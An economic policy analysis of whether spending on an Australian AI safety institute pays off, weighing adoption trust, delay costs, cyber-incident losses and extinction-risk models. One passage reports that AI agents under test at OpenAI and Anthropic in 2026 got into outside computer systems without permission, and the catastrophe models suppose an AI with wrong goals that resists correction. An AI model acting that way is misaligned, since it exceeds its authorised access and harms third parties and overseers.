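Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, told Congress that government safety standards and testing helped the early American aviation, car and medicine industries win consumers' trust and lead their markets. He cited nuclear power as an example of what accidents can do to an industry. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) likewise warned of "AI's Chernobyl moment". Matheny offered no evidence for his examples, but researchers have studied several of them.

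Nuclear accidents turned people against nuclear power. *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion* (Rosa and Dunlap, 1994) traces how American support for new plants fell after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and again after Chernobyl. But the industry was already declining when Three Mile Island made things worse. American utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, largely because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

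Japan is a clearer case. It shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and had to import more fuel, which made electricity more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that the resulting cut in home heating killed more people than the accident did. This supports Matheny's view that losing acceptance after an accident can do more harm than the accident, though it is also a warning about excessive caution.

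An accident would be less likely to stop all use of AI than to shut down a country's nuclear power. A government can close reactors with a few orders, but AI is already on millions of phones and office computers, and many people use it without trusting it. An accident could more easily stop one kind of use, such as AI in hospitals or on the roads.

American aircraft makers and airlines pressed for the federal aviation safety law of 1926 because they thought too few people would fly without it. Passenger numbers then grew enormously, but flying also became faster and cheaper, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from safety.

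Later research suggests that passengers are not very sensitive to accidents. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found little sign that people avoided an airline after a fatal crash. Passengers do seem to mind inconvenience, so a safety measure can reduce use even if it works. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) found that screening checked baggage cut passenger numbers by about 6 per cent.

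Aviation also differs from AI in who is harmed. Passengers can die in a crash, so they have a strong reason to care about an airline's safety record. AI's customers have less reason to care about misuse, because the victims are often other people.

Drug approval surely helps patients and doctors trust new drugs, but it can also keep drugs from reaching patients. From 1962, American companies had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the law changed, and calculated that patients lost more than they gained from it. Other economists blamed the law for only part of the fall, since fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too.

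Drug approval is compulsory, unlike an AI safety institute's testing. An approved drug also stays the same for decades, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months of the test.

### What a month's delay would cost

If safety work slows adoption, the large forecasts that advocates quote count against funding it. Australia's projected gain is A$115 billion a year, so one month of it is worth A$9.6 billion, or 96 times the proposed annual budget.

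If new safety rules put every business a month behind in adopting AI, the loss would build up gradually. Suppose AI's annual gain rises evenly to the Productivity Commission's A$116 billion over ten years, or by A$11.6 billion a year. A one-month delay would then reduce the gain by about A$970 million in each of those years. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the ten years of losses are worth about A$6.8 billion today.

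The institute's full cost over the same ten years, including the cost of taxation, has a present value of about A$880 million. The one-month delay costs nearly eight times as much, and a four-day delay would cost as much as the institute.

An institute seems unlikely to delay AI adoption across the whole economy, though. A more realistic risk is that Australia's planned regulator makes developers wait a month for an evaluation of a new model, while businesses keep using the old one. If the new model would make AI 2 per cent more valuable, the wait would cost about A$190 million, based on forecast gains of A$115 billion a year. That is more than the institute's full annual cost of A$125 million.

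The wait might cost less than this, or nothing, because testers can work while a company prepares its release and businesses are often slow to adopt AI anyway. Of the British businesses in DSIT's survey that had adopted AI, 71 per cent had considered it for around a year first. A month's delay to a new model would have made little difference to many of them.

Rules meant to encourage people to use a technology can also keep products off the market. The preamble to the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gave trust in the digital economy as one of the law's purposes, much as ministers now do for AI safety. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect in 2018, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Many of the lost apps probably had few users,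 and the law protects privacy as well as building trust.

The cost of delay also strengthens Matheny's argument. If a serious accident early in the decade set Australia's adoption back by a year, the loss would be worth about A$80 billion today. Reducing the chance of such an accident by 1.1 percentage points would then cover the cost of ten years of the institute's work, even if that work had no other benefit.

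### Can experts prevent clumsy rules?

Research on the US Food and Drug Administration offers some support for Chaney's claim in Pearls and Irritations that technical advice leads to better rules.

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Stern found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of medical device waited about seven months longer than companies that followed with similar ones. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, but approval became quicker once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that type of device. An AI institute that writes good tests could save developers time in the same way.

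More staff can also speed up safety reviews. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying fees that the FDA used to hire more reviewers, and it reached decisions much faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most 56,000 years from drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and companies later withdrew.

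Both studies concern an agency that already had the power to keep products off the market. They show that expertise can make a strict system faster, but not that it leads governments to choose a less strict one. For Australia, this is a reason to fund skilled evaluators once the new regulator exists, because developers would otherwise have to wait in line.

In DSIT's survey, 43 per cent of businesses that planned to adopt AI but hadn't yet done so said that unclear regulation was holding them back, compared with 28 per cent of all businesses. Those planning to adopt are the closest to a decision, so clear standards may increase adoption more than a general rise in trust would. The effect depends on the standards, because some businesses may not be able to afford to follow them.

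### The testing and assurance industry

Chaney also hopes that a strong institute would attract companies that test AI and check its compliance. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a British government report, counted 524 companies in Britain that supplied these services, known as AI assurance. They had more than 12,000 employees and about £1 billion a year in value added. The report estimated that the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035 if the government and industry removed barriers to growth.

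Only 84 of the 524 companies specialised in AI assurance. The others included consultancies and AI developers that sell it alongside other services, so the total depends on how much of their work is counted as assurance. The 2035 figure is a projection for a young industry and is at least as uncertain as the forecasts for AI itself.

It is also unclear how much the British institute contributed to this. London had plenty of auditors, lawyers and consultants before the institute opened in 2023, and some demand for their work on AI comes from European law. The institute might have helped by developing methods that private testers can use, but the number of companies doesn't show whether it did.

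The industry's revenue isn't a net gain to the country. When a British hospital pays a British company to check an AI tool, the fee is part of the cost of adopting the tool. The hospital may get good value, but an appraisal should count that value as safer or faster adoption and not add the fee to it. Sales to foreign customers are different because they bring in money from abroad, though the testers could usually have earned a living some other way.

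Suppose an institute adds 5 per cent to a £6.5 billion industry, all of it from exports, and the workers would otherwise have produced four fifths as much elsewhere. Both fractions are invented. The industry grows by £325 million a year, but the country is only £65 million better off, which is less than the £100 million a year that the British institute might soon cost. Australia has a smaller economy and would compete with Britain for the same customers.

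## What losses short of catastrophe could the spending prevent?

The value of preventing accidents and attacks depends on their cost, which is hard to establish. Most of the reliable figures are for computer failures and cyber attacks with no known link to AI.

### Jackson's four scenarios

Jackson, writing for RAND in July 2026, expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life. He takes the idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* explains why some systems fail however many safety devices they have. Two small faults can combine in a way no designer foresaw, for example by starting a fire and silencing the fire alarm. If the parts also depend closely on one another, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Businesses are now adding AI agents, which act fast and sometimes unpredictably, to systems that already have both weaknesses.

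Jackson considers how a safer latecomer might overtake the leader in four futures that lie between great abundance and human extinction:

- **Significant net benefit:** incidents are mostly small and stay within the firm that caused them.
- **Small net benefit:** incidents are larger or more frequent, and their costs come close to AI's benefits.
- **Small net cost:** damage regularly spreads through whole industries or countries, and costs slightly exceed benefits.
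- **Significant net cost:** the damage is nearly catastrophic and far exceeds the benefits.

He illustrates the two middle scenarios with a country that gets advanced AI later than the leader but has incident costs 5 per cent lower. He gives no amounts, so the table below uses invented ones. It assumes that AI benefits each country by 100 a year and that the second country starts two years after the leader.

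| Scenario | First country's incident costs | First country's net gain a year | Second country's net gain a year | When the second country overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant net benefit | 20 | 80 | 81 | After 162 years |
| Small net benefit | 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about 4 years |
| Small net cost | 105 | -5 | 0.25 | Ahead from the start |
| Significant net cost | 200 | -100 | -90 | Ahead from the start, though both lose |

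A 5 per cent advantage therefore decides the race only if the costs of incidents nearly equal or exceed AI's benefits. Jackson thinks the costs so far have been fairly modest and have fallen largely on the people and organisations that caused them. That is closest to the first scenario, in which a slightly safer country that is two years late won't catch up in anyone's lifetime. His argument is stronger as a reason to insure against a worse future than as a strategy for winning under current conditions.

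Jackson says he simplifies by assuming large benefits throughout, ignoring who gains and who loses within a country, and keeping each country's costs constant in his illustration. Constant costs seem the most doubtful assumption, because people who kept losing money on AI would presumably use less of it. But they might keep using it if the damage fell on others, and Jackson expects costs to spread more widely than benefits in the worse scenarios.

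That spread could also hurt the late adopter. Suppose the second country loses a total of 5 from the leader's accidents during the two years before it gets any benefit. In the third scenario, where it later gains only 0.25 a year, it would need 20 years to make up the loss.

Damage that spreads between companies is also a good argument for public money. A company that connects an unreliable agent to its suppliers' systems puts them at risk without bearing their losses, and a careful company may not invest in protection if it expects to be harmed through a careless partner anyway. Hinton (2026), in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*, gives figures for cyber incidents in general. Among organisations rated by the credit agency Moody's, the share hit through a third party rose from 19 per cent in 2020 to 39 per cent in 2025.

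But many of Jackson's remedies don't involve testing AI models. A firm can limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, and a power company can make sure it can still run the grid by hand.

### What past failures cost

The usual reference point for a large accident is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which did not involve AI. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Gorelick (2024) reported that the outage grounded planes, closed businesses and stopped markets. Jackson puts the cost at more than $5 billion for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide.

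Such figures come from models, because nobody collects every victim's financial accounts. The American figure matches the $5.4 billion in Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages, concluded that the failure had disrupted 124 of America's 500 largest companies and used its own model to estimate their direct losses. Its *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives an average loss of $44 million per company, with industry averages ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Parametrix published these estimates five days after the outage, long before most of the companies could have known their own losses.

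The $5.4 billion figure leaves out Microsoft, all smaller companies and the knock-on effects on customers, so the full cost to the United States was probably higher. But a company's loss can be larger than the country's. If a passenger whose flight was cancelled bought a ticket from another airline, the second airline gained the sale that the first one lost.

Insurance estimates offer a rough check on the worldwide figure. Parametrix expected insurers to cover 10 to 20 per cent of the large American companies' losses. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. If insurers covered the same share everywhere, total losses were between $2 billion and $15 billion. Jackson's $13 billion falls inside that range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any plausible figure.

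Estimates also depend on whose losses they include, and an appraisal of public spending needs to include those of the whole country. ITPro's *Duck and coverage* puts the cost of two British cyber attacks in 2025 at £136 million for the retailer Marks & Spencer and £196 million for the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. It doesn't connect either attack with AI. Jaguar Land Rover's factories stopped for weeks, which left its suppliers without orders. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses large cyber attacks, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the country £1.9 billion, almost ten times what it cost the company.

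### Fraud and cyber attacks that use AI

The best measurements of cybercrime cover all attacks, whether or not the criminals used AI. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study in which Verizon, an American telecoms company, examined 69,683 insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Half of the claims from large companies exceeded about $283,000, and the top 2.5 per cent exceeded $22 million.

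The 140 in the headline comes from Cyberwrite, a company that sells risk models to insurers. It compared 26 documented attacks with the claims and found that the full losses could be up to 140 times the benchmark for the largest claims. Attacks tend to be well documented because they were unusually bad, so the multiple is a poor guide to losses from a typical attack. Cyberwrite also recommends that insurers base their coverage limits on the full economic loss, which its own models estimate.

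More recent insurance claims suggest that attacks are increasing. The Straits Times' *AI-fuelled cyberattacks drive claims surge at Japan insurers* (2026) reported that Tokio Marine received three times as many cyber claim notifications in October as usual, while claims at Sompo ran at two and a half times their average. These counts don't show how many of the attackers used AI, and more notifications don't necessarily mean much larger losses. Tokio Marine still expected its losses for the year to stay within its original plan.

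Figures for fraud have the same weakness. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, counted £1.17 billion stolen through fraud in 2024, whether or not AI was involved. The consultancy Deloitte, which advises banks on fraud, forecast in the same year that generative AI could raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027, but this forecast doesn't measure what AI has cost so far.

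AI's role in a fraud is sometimes clear. The engineering company Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with AI-generated imitations of his colleagues. But someone who falls for a fake invoice usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it. Even if one did, the loss isn't wholly due to AI, since the criminal might have written a slightly worse invoice without it.

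Insurance data could also miss losses that AI agents cause by accident. According to Business Standard's *AI poses new risks, makes assessment more complex* (2026), existing policies may not clearly cover an agent's unauthorised actions.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside computer systems without permission. AFP linked these incidents to growing pressure on governments to regulate AI but gave no figure for their cost. The victims would have had to find out what the agents had reached, change passwords and perhaps rebuild some machines. This may not cost much if nothing sensitive leaks, as seems to have been the case with the Australian government website.

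These incidents happened while developers were training and testing their models, so they don't simply strengthen the case for more testing. Better containment by the developers might have prevented them. A public institute that tests how well agents can hack runs a similar risk, so part of its budget has to be spent on containing the agents.

Flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP led to the website shutdowns of 22 October. These affected far more people, since about 70 per cent of the world's websites use the language. The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026) reported that authorities from the United States to Japan told operators to install a fix immediately or take their sites offline. Business Today's *What is PHP* (2026) lists Dutch government services, hospital websites and the Port of Rotterdam among those affected, and an American software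 firm warned customers that they might have trouble paying their staff.

Officials described the disruption as limited. The British prime minister's office said no large public-facing critical services were affected, and Japan's government said it had received no reports of damage (The Korea Times, *Rush to patch software flaw that could impact 70% of websites worldwide*, 2026).

Successful attacks also seem to have been rare. *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* (Howard, 2026) reported millions of attempts but no confirmed break-ins by 23 October. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

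Insurers had not received many claims by early November. The cyber insurer Coalition told its readers to expect a delay, because criminals often get into a system weeks before they demand a ransom or steal data. Coalition stands to gain from the warning, but the delay is plausible.

Estimates of what the shutdowns cost are hard to find. Business Today reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified over 22.6 million potentially vulnerable PHP installations. As a very rough estimate, if each took an hour to fix at $50 an hour, the repairs would cost about $1.1 billion, not counting lost sales. The real repair cost may be much lower, since a hosting company can fix thousands of sites at once and many owners will have done nothing.

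Counting the whole cost as harm from AI would also be misleading. The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, said that the flaws had been known about since at least 2024 and blamed the delay in fixing them partly on a lack of resources. The shutdowns may have prevented a larger loss, since the damage could have been much greater if criminals had exploited the flaws first. A modest grant to PHP's maintainers might have got the flaws fixed earlier, avoiding both the shutdowns and the risk of that larger loss.

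### A £5 billion incident

Suppose a British institute costs £66 million a year, as the AI Security Institute did in 2025/26, and tries to prevent an incident that would cost the country £5 billion. To cover its budget, it has to lower the yearly probability of the incident by

£66 million ÷ £5,000 million = 0.0132,

or 1.32 percentage points. Adding 25 per cent for the economic cost of taxation raises this to 1.65 points. Whether that is a lot to ask depends on how likely the incident was in the first place.

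| Yearly chance without the institute | Chance needed to break even | Share of such incidents it must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.35% | 8% |
| 10% | 8.35% | 17% |
| 5% | 3.35% | 33% |
| 2% | 0.35% | 83% |
| 1% | Impossible | More than all of them |

The size of the risk limits how much an institute can save. If a £5 billion loss has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, preventing it entirely would save an average of £50 million a year, which is less than the institute's budget.

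£5 billion is a high figure to assume, more than two and a half times the £1.9 billion that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover is estimated to have cost the country. For a £1.9 billion loss, the institute would need to cut the probability by 4.3 percentage points. If £5 billion were the worldwide cost and Britain bore a tenth of it, the institute would need a cut of 16.5 points, unless the government also valued the savings to other countries. But an institute works on several dangers at once, and the benefits add up. Preventing an accident could also avoid a loss of public trust that would slow AI adoption.

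The institute could also break even by making incidents less severe. If the chance of an incident is 10 per cent a year, the average loss is £500 million a year, so cutting the damage from each incident by 16.5 per cent would save as much as preventing 16.5 per cent of incidents. Jackson has this kind of saving in mind when he writes about resilience.

For the testing of AI models, the benefit depends on a chain of events. Suppose again that the yearly chance of a £5 billion attack is 10 per cent, and make the following guesses:

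- In half of such attacks, the criminals couldn't succeed without AI.
- In half of those, they rely on a model that the institute has tested.
- In half of those, the test led to a fix that the developer wouldn't have made anyway.
- In half of those, the criminals find no way around the fix.

If each of the four guesses is one half, the institute prevents one attack in sixteen. That lowers the yearly chance of an attack by about 0.6 points and saves £31 million a year, well short of the institute's full cost of £82.5 million. If each guess is three quarters instead, the institute prevents almost a third of the attacks and saves £158 million a year. Fairly small changes in the four guesses therefore reverse the conclusion, and there is currently little evidence to show which values are right.

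### Who prevented the incident?

Experience won't quickly show whether the spending is paying off. If the chance of a £5 billion incident fell from 10 per cent to the 8.35 per cent needed to break even, it would take about 2,500 years of records to have a good chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standards.

A single near miss is also hard to interpret, because nobody can observe what would have happened in October without the warnings. The small number of PHP break-ins could mean that the warnings and shutdowns worked, or that the flaws were hard to exploit, which is why some of the experts in the ITPro article thought the threat was exaggerated. The attackers may also be waiting to attack later.

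Many organisations also worked on the same problem. Volunteers and companies wrote and installed the fixes, and national cyber agencies told people to use them. Insurers had their own reasons to help. Hinton notes that the insurer Coalition scans its customers' systems for weaknesses, and that another insurer, Chubb, has a policy clause giving customers 45 days to fix a published flaw. If a safety institute, a cyber agency, an insurer and a software company each claimed full credit for preventing the same £100 million loss, the benefits in their appraisals would add up to £400 million.

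Appraisers should judge each organisation by what would have happened if the others had acted and it had not. This test can undervalue organisations that back each other up. If the institute and the software company would each have caught a flaw alone, removing either one changes nothing, so each appears worthless, even though removing both would cost £100 million. Appraisers should therefore also ask how often the other defences fail, because a second check is worth most when the first is unreliable.

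A government could study smaller, more frequent losses by offering security checks to a random half of the small businesses that apply, and later comparing the two halves' insurance claims. An institute that tests AI models could record whether the developer already knew about each weakness, how soon it fixed the problem and whether the same attack worked again a few months later. Those records would reduce the guesswork about whether tests lead to fixes, though they couldn't show how many attacks would have followed without the fixes.

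## How much spending do models of catastrophic risk justify?

An institute that prevents frauds and outages has to justify its budget by avoiding losses of millions or billions. A catastrophe that killed most of humanity would be thousands of times worse, and some economists who have modelled one conclude that governments should spend several per cent of national income on AI safety. The spending these models justify ranges from nothing to almost all consumption. Much of that variation comes from guesses about how likely the catastrophe is and how much spending can reduce the risk.

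### A price for a small risk of death

The models rely on the value of a statistical life, which economists work out from choices about small risks. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death for $1,000 more pay, one of them will die on average and together they get $10 million, which implies a value of $10 million per life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that American agencies rely mainly on wages like these, while European ones tend to ask people what they would pay. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

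Jones applies the same reasoning to AI. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than America's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. If the risk falls within the next two decades, people could spread the payment over 20 years, at over 5 per cent of GDP a year. This is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk, and a programme that removes a tenth of it is worth a tenth as much.

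Jones also points to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP by cutting back on economic activity to avoid it. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so he suggests that spending a similar share of GDP on AI safety could be worthwhile.

He admits that the comparison has limits, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 per cent was the right amount. Paying 4 per cent of a year's GDP against a 0.3 per cent risk is equivalent to paying about 13 per cent against a 1 per cent risk, and 13 per cent spread over ten years is only 1.3 per cent a year. People who stayed at home during the pandemic also knew roughly how this protected them, whereas a taxpayer who funds AI safety research knows much less about what it will do.

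### Jones's model

To include the effectiveness of spending, Jones imagines an average person with income y who spends x of it on reducing a one-off risk of extinction and consumes the rest. The risk comes at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

- u is the utility, or satisfaction, that the person gets from consumption during the period.
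- δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x.
- V is the value of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives.
- β discounts that later value, at 1 per cent a year.

Spending lowers the risk according to the formula

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how quickly money removes it. In the baseline case, the risk starts at 1 per cent, money can remove at most half of it, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. A year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, as Jones notes in his slides from August 2025.

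The best level of spending is the one at which the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it adds through a better chance of survival:

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk from one more dollar of safety spending, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones rearranges this into a form that is easier to use:

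s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The last term, v, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. It is about 180 for the average American, who consumes $56,000 a year. With a risk of 1 per cent and a cautious 0.01 for η, the right side is 0.018, so the best level of spending is about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

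The full model gives much larger answers. Jones starts from the baseline and changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk of extinction that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
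| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 5 years away | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Better technology for reducing risk can lower the optimal level of spending. If spending a year's GDP would remove four fifths of the removable risk instead of half, optimal spending falls from 15.8 to 12.5 per cent of GDP, because the smaller sum removes more of the risk.

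Because his inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. Spending a year's GDP would remove between 0 and 99 per cent of that removable share. A life was valued at $5 million to $15 million, and the danger was 5 to 20 years away. The justified spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent.

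The best level of spending is zero when the risk is small or when spending does little to reduce it. Jones's rule of thumb for identifying these cases is to multiply three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the amount people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below one, spending nothing is best. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the product would be 0.3, so the best level of spending would be zero.

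### A problem with the units

These answers look too large given the model's inputs. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and cuts each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. If a life is valued at $10 million, that cut is worth $25,000, so the spending would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Yet the model's recommended spending over the decade is more than one and a half years' GDP.

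The cause seems to be a mismatch between years and decades. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but measures the income that pays for safety over the whole ten-year period. Treating the two as if they were in the same units makes survival look ten times as valuable, relative to its cost, as it should. His short calculation avoids this because it divides the $100,000 by the number of years.

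Dividing the value of life by ten in the model has the same effect as dividing the initial risk by ten. Optimal spending in the baseline then falls to zero, and most of the random runs would probably give zero too. The cautious estimate of 1.8 per cent of GDP becomes 0.18 per cent.

But his model still supports large budgets. With the units corrected, it justifies spending 15.8 per cent of GDP if the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, and 8.3 per cent if the risk is 5 per cent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. With everything else at baseline, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. Even at a risk of 1 per cent, counting one future generation would justify spending a few per cent of GDP.

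The baseline's assumptions about small budgets are also pessimistic. In Jones's formula, the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the hundredth, but a country that has done little so far can presumably start with its best projects. In the slides he calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or $100 billion a year. Over ten years that would cost $1 trillion. The lives of 340 million Americans, at $10 million each, come to $3,400 trillion, so the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points. That reduction is two and a half times what the baseline formula predicts for this sum, but it is not unreasonable to hope for.

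Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford Graduate School of Business, that he couldn't give an exact figure for how much spending is justified, but that it was far more than current spending. He suggested at least 1 per cent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, which is thousands of times what governments give their safety institutes.

### Giving up a tenth of consumption

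*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches even higher figures. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or does something comparably bad. The paper models a planner who acts for everyone and faces an AI that can do all human work. If all goes well, the economy grows by 5 to 40 per cent a year. If the AI has the wrong goals, it may kill everyone immediately. An AI that starts well but can't be corrected may do so later.

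They ask what share of consumption people would give up every year, for ever, to be certain of the good outcome. They assume growth of 30 per cent a year and a discount rate of 3 per cent for the following answers.

| Danger removed | Share of consumption given up each year |
|---|---|
| 1% chance of extinction at once, then a 1% chance after 50 years | 25% |
| 10% chance of extinction at once | 87.5% |
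| 10% chance at once, then a 10% chance after 50 years | 93.9% |
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |

For the smallest of these dangers, which they match to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimate, the answer is at least 10 per cent for every growth rate and discount rate they try. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety.

Their figure is so much higher than Jones's 1 per cent partly because they calculate what safety would be worth if someone could sell it, without accounting for how effective the spending would be. A patient might pay £50,000 for a guaranteed cure, but that doesn't make it sensible to spend £50,000 on a drug that works one time in a hundred. Jones's model includes the chance that safety spending doesn't work, which is why the optimal amount in his model can be zero.

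Growiec and Prettner also count much more as lost in an extinction. They include an endless future, while Jones's baseline includes only the remaining lives of people alive today. At 30 per cent growth, consumption would be about 20 times as high after ten years, and extinction would destroy that too.

Their estimate also depends on the level of consumption at which life is worth no more than death. Today's consumption, inferred from their results, seems to be about 47,000 times that threshold, which would fit American consumption in dollars and a threshold of $1 a year. If the threshold were $1,000 a year, their lowest figure for the small danger would fall from 12 per cent of consumption to about 5 per cent.

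Their figures are also cautious in assuming that extra consumption loses value fairly slowly as people get richer, which makes the gains from AI attractive. Under the assumption they think more realistic, the planner would either give up nearly all consumption to avoid extinction or refuse to build the AI at all.

### Projected gains on the other side of the account

If a country can refuse to build a dangerous AI, the projected gain becomes a reason to accept risk. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) studies that choice. In its model, society must decide how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone.

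It should stop when

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right side is 10, and the left side is about 6 in the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000. As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to extra consumption, so the left side rises and at some point society switches the AI off. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the right side would be 5, which is less than the left side, so society should never switch the AI on.

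How soon the left side reaches 10 depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility. The left side then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold to bring it to 10, which takes 40 years. Over that time, society accepts a one in three chance of extinction.

Now suppose utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. A person has 6 units of utility today, 6.5 after consumption doubles, and never more than 7. The AI then runs for only four and a half years, consumption rises by 57 per cent, and society accepts a 4 per cent risk.

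Jones also works out the largest one-off risk that society should take in return for a permanent change. He assumes that the economy would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year.

| Value of extra consumption | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Falls faster (7 − 1/c) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
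| Falls faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited wealth adds little in the lower rows, because people who already live comfortably gain little from more consumption. But if AI cured enough diseases to halve the death rate, society could accept a risk of catastrophe above 25%, because it would be trading one risk of death for another. The case for developing AI quickly is therefore stronger when it rests on medical gains rather than GDP.

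The forecasts that politicians quote are far smaller than these gains. The A$116 billion forecast by the Productivity Commission would make Australia about 4.3 per cent richer. If consumption rose by that much immediately and permanently, it would be worth accepting an extinction risk of at most about 0.7 per cent. This holds whether utility is logarithmic or follows 7 − 1/c, because the speed at which extra consumption loses value hardly matters for a gain this small. A 1 per cent risk of extinction would outweigh the gain, so people who take such a risk seriously have little reason to base the case for safety spending on the A$116 billion.

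A larger gain makes building the AI more attractive, but once a country has decided to build it, the gain also makes safety worth more. Jones's 2025 paper starts after that decision, when a richer future means people have more to lose.

When AI's projected gains are large, delaying it for safety also means giving up more. Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's earlier paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, tests a six-month pause that lowers the AI's yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. With 30 per cent growth to follow, the pause made people worse off in most of his cases. It helped only when extra consumption kept much of its value, and then only with a low discount rate or the larger cut in risk. Houlden also allows for ordinary growth without AI, which makes society less willing to run the dangerous system. In one case, this cut the time society should run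 it from 37 years to 15.

### The case without distant generations

The best-known argument for spending heavily on extinction risks is that an enormous number of people might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think this argument is a poor guide for governments. Many voters don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed. The argument would also justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. For example, it could justify cutting pensions and healthcare to pay for underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation, but a democratic government that tried this would soon lose office.

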